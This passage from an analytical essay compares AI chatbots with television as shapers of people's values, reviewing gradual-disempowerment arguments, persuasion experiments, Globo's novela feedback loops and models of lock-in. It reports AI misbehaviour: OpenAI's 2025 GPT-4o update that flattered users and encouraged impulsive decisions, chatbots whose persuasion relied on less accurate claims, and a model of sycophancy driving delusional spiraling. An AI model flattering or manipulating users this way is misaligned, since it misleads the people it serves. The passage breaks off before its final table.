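Kulveit and colleagues, like Hanson, treat culture as something that evolves. Until now a story, custom or belief could spread only through people who took it up and handed it on, so an idea that ruined those people tended to ruin its own chances of spreading. The Shakers, a Christian sect that gave up sex, could grow only by converting outsiders or adopting children. They had a few thousand members at their height in the nineteenth century and have a handful today.

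This limit was loose. It did not protect people outside the group, since a Hutu listener could learn to hate his Tutsi neighbors and stay healthy himself. It also allowed much misery inside the group, because a wife who thinks she deserves her beatings can still raise daughters who think the same. But a culture that most of its members couldn't survive would not last long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts this part of the argument in economic terms, saying that cultures had to keep people productive and therefore alive.

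Printing, film and broadcasting made copying cheaper, but culture still needed people. Someone wrote a book, a publisher decided it was worth printing, and a reader who liked it lent it to a friend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace people in making, choosing and passing on culture. One system might write a song, another pick an audience for it and a third recommend it to other systems, so the song could succeed without any person having liked it.

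Infections offer a rough comparison. A disease that passes only from person to person can't confine everyone to bed, because some people must be well enough to spread it, but one that lives in a town's water tank can make everyone ill and still infect the next person who drinks. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could similarly store ideas and keep spreading them even when they harm the people who hold them.

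They concede that culture has always shaped what people want, so they can't make the simpler complaint that AI would interfere with wants that used to be people's own. They worry that, with AI, whatever shapes people's wants would no longer depend on people being in good enough condition to pass it on.

They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in culture. In the relative case, people have a smaller share of influence over culture, though they may enjoy better stories and music than ever. In the absolute case, the culture around them works against their interests, and they can't do much about it. The relative case is familiar, since most people in most centuries have had little say in the culture they lived in. A viewer in a small Brazilian town in 1980, for example, had next to no influence over the novelas. But the writers who did have influence would live out their lives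 in the country they were changing, as would their children and parents.

### Whether audiences could hold culture in check

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that AI may come to produce most culture, but argues that people would still constrain that culture because they consume and pay for it. AI systems, unlike human producers, could promote an ideology in favor of human extinction without dying of it, but the ideology would find few buyers. If AI-made culture exploited people, they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others, including the next generation, would copy those who were flourishing.

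This answers the most extreme fears well, but it is weaker on slow harms. Brazilian viewers probably did copy people who seemed to be flourishing, but no serial could have shown them a shortage of workers in 2050. The answer also relies on people's wants staying fixed and keeping culture in check, when the worry is that culture will change those wants. And it depends on people keeping most of the wealth, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt will happen.

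The essay ends with a version of the story that its author found more convincing than expected. In that version, people prefer systems that play down what humanity is losing, and they see the few objectors' warnings as attacks on their own status.

How cheaply AI can produce material may matter as much as who pays for it. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, partly because the aristocracy had no defender nearly as funny. If AI makes wit almost free, every side of a dispute can have plenty of it, and audiences can choose material for its views instead. That could protect people from ideas hostile to them, because even a small budget would pay for an entertaining reply. It would also spare them criticism they would rather not hear, and plenty of moral progress began with such criticism.

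### Three reasons for special scrutiny

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) makes a different argument, based on what people already do with AI. It discusses how shared concepts, images and stories affect the lives people can imagine for themselves. The word "affordance" comes from psychology, where it means what an object offers a particular user. A staircase offers a way up to most people, but not to someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, a story may help one viewer imagine a new possibility and do nothing for another, depending on her schooling, expectations and the people around her. This fits the Indian villages, where educated women responded to cable and unschooled women mostly did not.

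Fazelpour and Magnani call AI's influence more potent but less public than that of older media. Chatbots adapt to the person using them, and people treat them as tutors, coaches or even partners, so users may take up a chatbot's suggestions more readily than a film's, though experiments are needed to measure how much more readily. A chatbot's advice about what to do with one's life also usually reaches one person in private, whereas everyone can discuss an advertisement or a television show.

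AI's influence has also been called "ecological". Novelists, advertisers, game designers and scientists now use AI in their work, so someone who never opens a chatbot will still come across its suggestions in films and magazines, often without knowing it. Each writer may get more varied ideas from AI while the culture as a whole becomes less varied, because so many writers consult the same systems.

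The remaining reason is that a few companies control those systems. When many people produce culture independently, an odd ideal in one place meets alternatives elsewhere, but an accidental pattern in the output of a handful of systems that supply most of the culture can become a norm. Fazelpour and Magnani don't think freely available models or personalization (fitting messages to the individual) will solve this, because computing power and data remain concentrated and a user who customizes a model still chooses from a range that somebody else set.

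Fazelpour and Magnani illustrate the danger with an informal test. Schoolgirls had played a central part in the Iranian protests against compulsory hijab, so they asked the image generator DALL-E to show Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures had holographic tablets, drones and environmentally friendly buildings, but showed the country's social and political rules unchanged. A few pictures from one system prove little, and Fazelpour and Magnani say the test was not an audit. But it does raise the worry that AI might help keep people's values as they are, which is the opposite of the usual worry that it will change them too much. The novelas, by contrast, showed viewers a kind of family they hadn't seen before.

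Fazelpour and Magnani introduce the term "aspirational harm" for cases where AI distorts or narrows the possibilities people can imagine. Pictures that always show women caring for others might be statistically fair and respectful but still make it harder for a girl to imagine herself doing anything else.

Fazelpour and Magnani note that the concept extends to other media, so it is not a new standard for a new technology. We could use it to criticize a television network whose heroines were all rich and beautiful. Their three reasons make a good case for scrutinizing AI more closely, but they don't show that we need a different standard from the one we would use for television.

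### How much of this is new

Fazelpour and Magnani credit the word "ecological" to the media critic Neil Postman. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, Postman (1998) compared a new medium to a drop of red dye that colors a whole beaker of water. He said that the printing press likewise changed all of Europe, and that television gave a new color to every American campaign, home, school and church. So an ecological effect can't separate AI from television. Fazelpour and Magnani add that such effects seldom become apparent as quickly as they have with generative AI, but speed is a difference of degree.

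Postman meant this as a warning. He thought the consequences of new technologies were vast, often unpredictable and largely irreversible, and he complained that television executives, who only wanted money, had turned politics into entertainment. He also noticed that people soon stop seeing a technology as something anyone decided on. He said the average American would find a proposal to limit television broadcasts to between five and eleven in the evening as ridiculous as a proposal to change the hour of sunrise. Someone persuaded by Postman that AI resembles television might well conclude that society had been too relaxed about television.

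Concentrated control also predates AI. Globo had a near-monopoly on novelas in Brazil. A few AI companies might have that position in many countries at once, which would be the same problem on a much larger scale.

Private influence predates AI, though privacy looks like a more promising difference than some, since a whole street used to watch the same television episode. Readers wept over *Clarissa* alone, and the Catholic confessional was private, conversational and fitted to the individual, with priests on several continents answering to one authority. It therefore had most of the features that people find troubling in chatbots. But the Church needed a priest in every confessional, and he could soften or quietly ignore a rule that he had seen do harm in his parish. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this dependence on people.

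### Earlier claims that this time was different

People have often said that the latest medium was unlike anything before it. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives several examples. Eighteenth-century critics worried about a mania for reading novels. In 1935 Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, called radio worse than earlier media because no lock would keep it out of the home. Gruenberg also remarked that films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks had each alarmed parents in much the same way. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she compared some of these children to alcoholics. In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped bring about laws restricting them.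 Teenage aggression remained a problem, and politicians and parents later blamed it on video games and YouTube.

Orben argues that each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people first think, and that researchers waste years by starting afresh each time. This is a reason to read the old studies and to distrust the mere impression that AI is different, since people had the same impression about radio.

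But the history of panics doesn't show that the media were harmless. Most of the panics Orben describes were about children's health, addiction and aggression, and few were about changes in a whole population's values. American experts feared the wrong thing about radio. They worried about crime dramas while broadcasts in Germany were winning votes for the Nazis and, later, encouraging people to denounce Jews.

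Orben doesn't conclude that worries about technology are baseless. She quotes David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become obvious, so much else has adjusted to it that controlling it is slow and expensive. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague later described research on digital harms, in a report in *Science*, as stuck in a "failing cycle" and too slow to let governments and society hold technology companies to account.

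### AI as a way of using what other people know

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case that AI differs only in degree. It compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into its training and with the workers who rated its answers.

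They write that thinking of AI as a technology of the same sort as print and television should raise our estimate of its effects. Print and television, they note, prompted "reasonable worries" about misinformation and malign cultural forces. They add that the remedies for earlier technologies, such as libel law for print, came about only because people worked hard for them.

Their account depends on the claim that people create new beliefs and values while technologies transmit and organize them. They support this claim partly with their view that AI systems in early 2025 were very far from human abilities to explore the world and set new goals. That assessment is now badly out of date, because AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and make discoveries. Whether any of them has originated a value that people then adopted is a separate question and much harder to answer.

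The Brazilian evidence suggests that this may matter less than it seems. If a limit on the size of a novela's cast can help start a value change, so can a chance pattern in a model's answers, even if the model values nothing. So AI can be a source of new values as well as a channel for old ones, but sources without intentions existed before AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi say that AI is obviously not just one of the social technologies of the past, but they place it in an industrial revolution that has been going on for two centuries. They point out that markets and bureaucracies destroyed older and more intimate forms of social life and often operate without regard for what happens to particular people. But markets and bureaucracies still need people to buy and to work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems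 that would keep going without them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) does not support either side, despite its title. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they use the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. The large-scale risks they expect from normal AI include inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press, but not value change. Value change is also absent from the four theses that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan present as their worldview in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). One of those theses is that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the pace of technical progress will. If that applied to culture, people would have time to notice AI taking over their part in it. It may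 not apply there, because teenagers can use AI on their phones without the approval that a hospital must give before its staff can use a new system.

### Where a difference in kind would begin

A woman who asks a chatbot whether a husband may hit his wife reads the answer, decides what she thinks of it and perhaps tells her sister. Although AI composed the answer, she is still a host in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues mean. If the advice wrecks her life, her sister will see that and be less inclined to follow it.

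In other areas people have already given up more of the work. Software chooses much of what they watch and read, though it usually learns from what they click on and how long they stay. Their reactions still count, but only crudely, because people often click on things they wouldn't recommend to anyone.

So the argument about hosts describes a possible future difference in kind, while the differences we can see now are of degree. If chatbots made a village less tolerant of wife-beating this year, the argument would give us no reason to withhold the approval we gave cable television. We might have other reasons, such as doubts about who controls the chatbots, but those would apply to a television network too.

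One sign that a difference in kind was approaching would be a rise in the share of what people read, watch and hear that no person wrote, selected or forwarded before it reached them. This would be a better measure than the share of culture that AI produces. Music services have begun counting the AI-made songs that people upload, but a song can't change anyone's values if nobody plays it, and a woman who generates a hundred songs and releases the one she likes has still selected it. To estimate the better measure, researchers would have to follow a sample of people for a week or so and trace where each item came from. They would need cooperation from the companies that deliver the items, whose records show whether an editor, a friend or a program put each one there.

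Even a high figure wouldn't settle the matter, because audiences could still stop what they disliked from spreading. When Indian viewers complained about the sermons in *Hum Log*, the makers toned them down. Stronger evidence would be ideas that kept spreading after people had turned against them or been harmed by following them. Suppose the residents of a region decided that some marriage advice was bad, stopped repeating it and told the chatbots so, but it became more common anyway because AI systems were learning it from one another's output. People would then have lost the influence that audiences had over radio and television, however imperfectly they used it.

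At that point we would need another standard. Each change in a long series could meet both the outcome standard and the process standard, leaving people content and undeceived, while they gradually lost any say in which change came next. To judge the series, we would have to ask whether people could still change its direction.

The same concern already gives us a reason for caution. When a newspaper replaces its last editor with software, it cuts only one job, but it has no one left on staff to read an article before publication and refuse to print it.

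## Whether conversation and personalization give AI a stronger hold on values

Unlike a television serial, a chatbot can reply to the woman watching it, and it may also have a record that she has two daughters and lives with her mother-in-law. Interactivity is a medium's ability to answer what an individual says, and personalization means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Either can occur without the other, since a chatbot can talk with a stranger and an advertiser can send a tailored message that nobody can reply to. People who worry about AI's influence often treat the two as a single power, but in experiments that separate them, conversation has a clear effect and personal data adds surprisingly little.

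### Talking and reading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about one of 707 political issues, in areas such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Most then talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and everyone rated the statements again. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

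Some participants only read a 200-word message that an AI had written. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41 percent) more than reading its message did, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.6 points (52 percent). That works out to a shift of about seven points from reading and about ten from conversation. Part of the difference may be due to the time spent, since most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A long essay by the same model would have been a fairer comparison.

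*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor customization was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Its experiments were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points, so I would put more weight on the British result.

A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation.

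The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including one to use storytelling. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The model was less persuasive than under the plain instruction when told to draw out people's views at length before arguing, or to present the issue in terms of their own moral values.

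Novelas worked differently, by showing viewers how a small family lived without arguing for having one. This is a difficulty for the parity argument, which assumes that AI changes values in much the same way as earlier media. The difference could count in AI's favor, because people can check a factual claim and reject it, but it is hard to say how they would check the example a heroine sets. However, few people would check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and the more persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

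### What personal data adds

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes the fear behind much of the discussion of personalization, which is that a "manipulation machine" could find each person's vulnerabilities and exploit them without human help.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing chatbots' arguments. They told a model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained models on conversations that came with details about the participant, such as age, education and party. They also trained a second model to use those details to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

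The comparison was with a chatbot that had no such data but could still talk to the participant. If someone objects that a new housing estate would flood her street, the chatbot can address that worry without knowing her age or how she votes. So the 0.43 points measure what personal data adds to a conversation, which already allows a good deal of tailoring. The data might add more to an advertisement, since the advertiser can't ask questions.

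Some studies seem to show larger gains from personal data. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give more money to the politician who used them. A participant who was one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about two dollars more, out of a hundred, to a politician with a liberal message instead of a conservative one. But a liberal may admire a liberal message, and pay to spread it, without changing her mind. The experiment also compared matched messages with ones written for the other side, which makes matching look more effective than a comparison with neutral messages would.

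Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters on 30 political issues when it had personal information about its audience. That comparison alone doesn't show how much the information contributed, because the opponents were people and GPT-4 might have beaten many of them without it.

These results could all be correct. Personal data seems to help most when the alternative is a message aimed at someone else, and least when the chatbot can ask the person directly. However, the experiments used little personal data, and none of the participants had confided in the chatbot for a year. A system that had discussed a woman's marriage with her in hundreds of conversations would have much more information about her than her age and political party.

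### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

The closest evidence to a direct comparison with television comes from elections. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). They ran similar experiments in 2025 with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Participants marked their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversations, those who had talked to opposing chatbots were further apart than their starting preferences would predict, by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

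David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but was "substantially bigger" than he would expect from video advertisements. Participants in the experiment watched no advertisements, so Rand's comparison relies on other research. It also matches a conversation of roughly six minutes (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*) against an advertisement that may last thirty seconds and that a campaign can show to the same voter twenty times. The 2.9-point gap combines a push toward Harris with a push toward Trump, so a fair comparison with advertising would count only one of them, unless the advertising figure also combined two.

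The journal published its referees' reports under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee wanted a more cautious claim about advertisements because the effects looked similar to those of earlier messages by humans after correcting for the number of tests. The main effects in all three countries survive such a correction in the published supplement, but this doesn't settle how they compare with advertising. According to the same reports, about 34 percent of the American effect remained after 41 days, close to the British figure.

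The referee who questioned the claim about advertisements also worried that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. But according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more resistant. Outside an experiment, few people are likely to volunteer to debate a candidate's merits. Television dramas did not depend on such volunteers, because viewers wanted to see what happened to the heroine. Chatbots may not depend on them either, since users may be eager to discuss their own marriages or jobs.

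In Poland, the researchers also varied what the chatbot could do. Telling it to avoid facts reduced the 9.9-point gap by 7.7 points. Removing personalization reduced it by only 1.6 points, with a margin of error that included zero. This is consistent with the British result.

The subject made an even bigger difference. In Massachusetts, about 500 people talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among those without extreme views, participants whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 23 points more favorable to it than those whose chatbot argued against it. That is about eight times the gap between the Harris and Trump groups. Most people had presumably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. A single figure for how persuasive chatbots are is therefore misleading, and it is hard to guess how much they would change attitudes to marriage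 or obedience. Those attitudes may be as firm as party loyalty in some places and unquestioned for years in others.

### From opinions to values

A voter can switch candidates because she has learned something about their tax plans, without changing her values. Several experiments have come closer to measuring changes in values. In one, by Teng and colleagues, participants still rated moral wrongs differently two weeks later.

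In that experiment, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant first rated a wrong above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if she rated it below 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, an effect called regression to the mean, so changes that would have happened without the chatbot could be attributed to it.

Teng and colleagues addressed this by also dividing the scenarios from the neutral conversations into those with high and low first ratings. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved but neither group of neutral ratings had, so the immediate effect looks real. By the follow-up, however, the high neutral ratings had fallen too, as regression to the mean would predict. The researchers conclude that persuasion lasted, because the ratings the chatbot had argued down did not fall significantly further over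 those two weeks. It may have lasted, but if high ratings drift down by themselves, the chatbot's lasting contribution was smaller than the full drop from 7.5 to 7.0. Choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have avoided the problem, because the drift would then have increased its measured effect as often as it reduced it.

It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. When the chatbot argued for leniency, it was instructed to raise matters such as the pressure a person was under or whether the harm could be undone. A participant who became more forgiving of a manager who promotes a relative may have cared about fairness as much as before but thought of an excuse she had overlooked. The chatbot's overall effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved had disappeared after two weeks.

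Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots they had built. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming someone, and the other reasoned from overall consequences. In their main study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with their assigned chatbot and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. Causing harm would produce a better overall result in only half of the dilemmas, so the researchers could compare answers to the two kinds and estimate separately how much weight a person gave to rules and to consequences.

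Each chatbot strengthened its participants' attachment to the kind of reasoning it used. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attachment to consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. This is better evidence of a lasting shift than Teng and colleagues have. But participants were judging dilemmas they had already discussed, so some may have remembered their conclusion about a case without adopting the principle behind it.

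A second study by Lyu and colleagues suggests that the effect can spread to other subjects. It involved 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without AI. Afterward everyone rated eleven policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The chatbot that reasoned from rules made people more attached to rules, and the researchers estimate that this attachment lowered their willingness to vote for each of the eleven policies. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how one attitude leads to another, and the study had no follow-up. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no such effect on any of the policies, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be.

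In all these experiments, the researchers had given the chatbot a side to argue or a principle to follow. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner would rather stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots' instructions didn't mention values and told them not to recommend anything.

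The questionnaire measured how highly people ranked personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, above social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. Compared with the readers, people who talked with a chatbot moved toward personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on which of the three chatbots they used. Most of the shift came from a higher ranking for success and status. Concern for others hardly fell in the scores that were not adjusted for how participants used the scale overall. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift.

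By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between talkers and readers had almost disappeared. The talkers had moved part of the way back toward social concerns, while the readers had drifted slightly toward personal ones. Because the effect did not last, it was not a value change, but even a temporary effect could matter in people's lives. Someone who consults a chatbot before every important decision might give ambition more weight each time she decides. She might move to another city for the salary, even though a questionnaire given at another time would show no change in her values.

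### Why the television studies do not fit on the same scale

The table shows why these results can't be ranked to determine whether cable television or a chatbot influences values more.

| Study | Exposure | Aim to persuade | Main result | Time of last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and Oster, India | Six or seven months of cable on average | Mostly none | Women accept beating in 0.19 fewer situations out of six | While cable continues |
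| La Ferrara and colleagues, Brazil | Years of Globo's signal | Mostly none | Yearly chance of a birth falls by half a percentage point | Up to ten years after the signal arrives |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nine minutes on average | Yes | Agreement moves 9.4 points out of 100 on average | One month |
| Teng and colleagues | Five minutes per scenario | Yes | Ratings of wrongs rise by 1.2 points or fall by 0.4 on a nine-point scale | Two weeks |
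| Lyu and colleagues | Discussion of 20 dilemmas | Yes | Groups differ by 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations | Two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to ten minutes | None | Priorities shift by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | The next task |

Researchers often convert different outcomes into standard deviations to compare them. Cable raised Indian women's autonomy score by 0.19 standard deviations, and the effect of Rahman and colleagues' chatbots was at least twice as large. But the chatbots' effect was gone by the next task, while the Indian women gave their answers after months of cable. Standard deviations can also make a small change look large. Teng and colleagues report an effect of 0.74 standard deviations for the chatbot that argued for leniency, but the average rating fell by only 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. The effect was large in standard deviations because participants'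 average ratings varied little.

Adjusting for time doesn't help. A woman who watched cable for an hour a day would watch about 180 hours in six months, as long as 1,200 of the British conversations. If each conversation added another 9.4 points, the total would be more than 11,000 points on a 100-point scale. Persuasion must level off, but none of these experiments shows where.

The strength of AI's hold on someone's values depends largely on how the effects of repeated conversations combine. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each moves her ten points in the same direction, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next. Just after each conversation she will have moved 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, approaching a limit of 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17. If the later conversations only repeat arguments she has already heard, she may never get past 10.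 If she stops after one conversation, the shift might keep decaying at the same rate, to less than a tenth of a point after six months, or it might settle at a permanent four points. Researchers who followed up only once, after a month, would measure four points in either case and couldn't tell which to expect.

A chatbot instructed to persuade also has more in common with *Hum Log*, which its makers designed to change viewers' attitudes, than with ordinary television. The counterpart to a cable serial is a chatbot that people ask about recipes and school fees, and that influences their values as a side effect. Only Rahman and colleagues come close to testing this side effect, and they tested one conversation.

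Births are even harder to compare with ratings. If Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth by half a percentage point every year for twenty years, there would be, on average, one fewer birth for every ten women. Nobody knows how many points on an agreement scale correspond to that. People's behavior can also change when their wishes don't. The radio campaign in Burkina Faso raised the use of contraception but did not change the number of children women wanted.

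The television studies also measured whole communities. A woman without a set could hear about the serials from a neighbor, and any change in her answers would count toward the effect of cable. Most of the chatbot experiments recruited separate individuals online, so they don't measure what happens when a participant tells her sister what the chatbot said. The sister might pass the influence on to others or talk the participant out of it.

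The evidence shows that AI can shift moral judgments quickly, that conversation helps it do so, and that some of these shifts last at least two weeks. It doesn't show whether AI has a stronger or weaker hold on values than television had. Most of the persuasion experiments used models that are now well out of date, so they may understate how persuasive current systems are.

### A study that would allow the comparison

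Teng and colleagues call for studies that follow people through months or years of exposure to AI, which none of these experiments did. To compare AI with television, such a study would need to expose similar people to both and ask them the same questions.

Researchers could choose villages where few people use chatbots and divide them at random into four groups. One group would get free access to a popular serial, another a free chatbot for everyday use, and a third the same chatbot instructed to encourage equality in marriage. The fourth would get nothing until the study was over. Interviewers would ask villagers about wife-beating, whether they prefer sons and how many children they want, without knowing what each village had received. They would return after six months, two years and five years, and also record school enrollment and births.

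The study would have to be large. Suppose the real effect were as big as the one Jensen and Oster reported for autonomy, 0.19 standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it in a comparison of two groups, the usual formula for the number of women in each is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.19² ≈ 434

That would be enough if researchers could assign each woman separately. But women in the same village tend to think alike, so each additional woman from a village adds less information. With 15 women per village and a modest correlation between them (0.05), each group would need about 740 women, or roughly 50 villages. Only 21 villages gained cable during the Indian study. To detect a fall in the birth rate from 9 percent a year to 8.5, researchers would have to follow about 10,000 women in each group for five years, even before allowing for similarities within villages.

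Participants would also have to consent, and telling them too much could change their answers. Researchers could tell every village simply that the study is about how media and chatbots affect opinions on family life. People might then watch themselves more carefully than usual, but they would do so in all four groups.

A company that runs a chatbot could test personalization much sooner. Many chatbots can now keep a memory of earlier conversations. With users' agreement, the company could switch this memory off for a random half of them for a year and ask everyone the same questions about work, family and obligation before and after. This would show whether a chatbot changes what people want more when it has a year's record of their lives than when it starts each conversation without one, but it wouldn't measure the effect of television.

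## Whether AI and its users form a loop that television did not

A company that studied its users for a year would probably change its chatbot during that time, partly because of how people had reacted to its earlier answers. This would form a feedback loop, in which a company adapts a medium to its audience's values, the medium influences those values, and the company adapts it again. The persuasion experiments measured only the chatbot's effect on people. If people's effect on the chatbot is strong, even small effects on people could build up. But television producers also adapted to their audiences, so we need to know whether AI's loop works differently.

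### How novelas changed while on air

Drawing mainly on interviews with writers and executives, Bittencourt Oguri, Chauvel and Carvalho Suarez (2009) describe in *O processo de criação das telenovelas* how Globo used its viewers' reactions. When a novela premiered, only 12 to 18 episodes were ready. After that the network produced and showed six a week, so a writer could respond to the audience within two or three weeks. Meters in a sample of homes recorded ratings minute by minute. Globo also held group discussions, usually around episodes 18, 36 and 54, and took about 50,000 calls a month from viewers.

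Viewers' reactions sometimes changed the plot. Viewers of *O dono do mundo* disliked the villain so much that the writer, Gilberto Braga, had to rework much of the story, and the ratings slowly recovered. When viewers of *Baila comigo* begged for a doomed character to live, the writer Manoel Carlos got permission from the head of the network to spare him. But in another novela he killed off a young man despite similar pleas, because he had a message to convey. Globo's head of quality said that 95 percent of the original outlines survived unchanged. He had some reason to play down interference with writers, but most of the changes that Bittencourt Oguri and colleagues describe do concern who lives, who falls in love and how long the story runs.

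The small families shown on Brazilian television, which may have lowered the country's birth rate, were at least partly the result of a limit on cast size. That limit had nothing to do with viewers' reactions, so it came from outside the loop between television and its viewers.

Audience feedback is also older than television. Rêgo writes in *Novelas, Novelinhas, Novelões* that writers of serial novels, which Brazilian newspapers began printing in the 1830s, worked to a plan but left it open to readers' reactions. Sponsors of radio serials learned about their audiences from sales. In the 1940s Colgate offered pictures of the actors to listeners who sent in a label from one of its products, and had to end the offer after 48,000 labels arrived in the first month.

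### How a chatbot learns from its users

OpenAI explained its own loop after an update went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly these steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on good answers, which people or earlier models have written.
2. The model writes new answers, and the developers adjust it to produce more of those that score well. Part of the score can depend on whether users like such answers.
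3. A small number of users try the new version, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they use it.
4. The company releases the new version, and users' reactions to it can influence the next one.

In April 2025 OpenAI began using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o. The resulting version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. The company finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

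Globo could respond faster in one respect, since a novela writer could change course within weeks, while OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But the AI loop is tighter in that a company can learn from what people write about marriage or obedience, whereas Globo mostly learned whether people kept watching, and one round of training can alter a model's answers on both subjects.

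A chatbot and its user can also form a much faster loop within a single conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who says what she believes and a chatbot that picks the piece of information that will best confirm it. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular, yet even a perfectly rational user can become more and more certain of something false if she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Television can't do this, because it can't choose the next scene to confirm what one viewer has just said. A flattering friend can create the same loop, but few people have such a friend available at all hours.

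### A model of false consensus

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give the most precise account of how the slower loop could go wrong. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs or values has become dominant and very hard to dislodge.

The model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating some quantity, such as the average income of people who grew up in small families. Each person keeps gathering imperfect evidence and tells the AI what she believes and how sure she is. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. Each person then treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. She becomes more confident than she should be and passes her new confidence on to the AI, which again treats it as new information, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

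Whether this does lasting damage depends on two levels of trust. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The group ends up with a false consensus if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows or shrinks on each trip from the people to the AI and back. At 0.25, only a quarter of that confidence comes back, and new evidence can still correct mistakes. At 1.44, the confidence grows by 44 percent on every trip and soon outweighs anything people learn for themselves. The table gives results for 100 people and one source.

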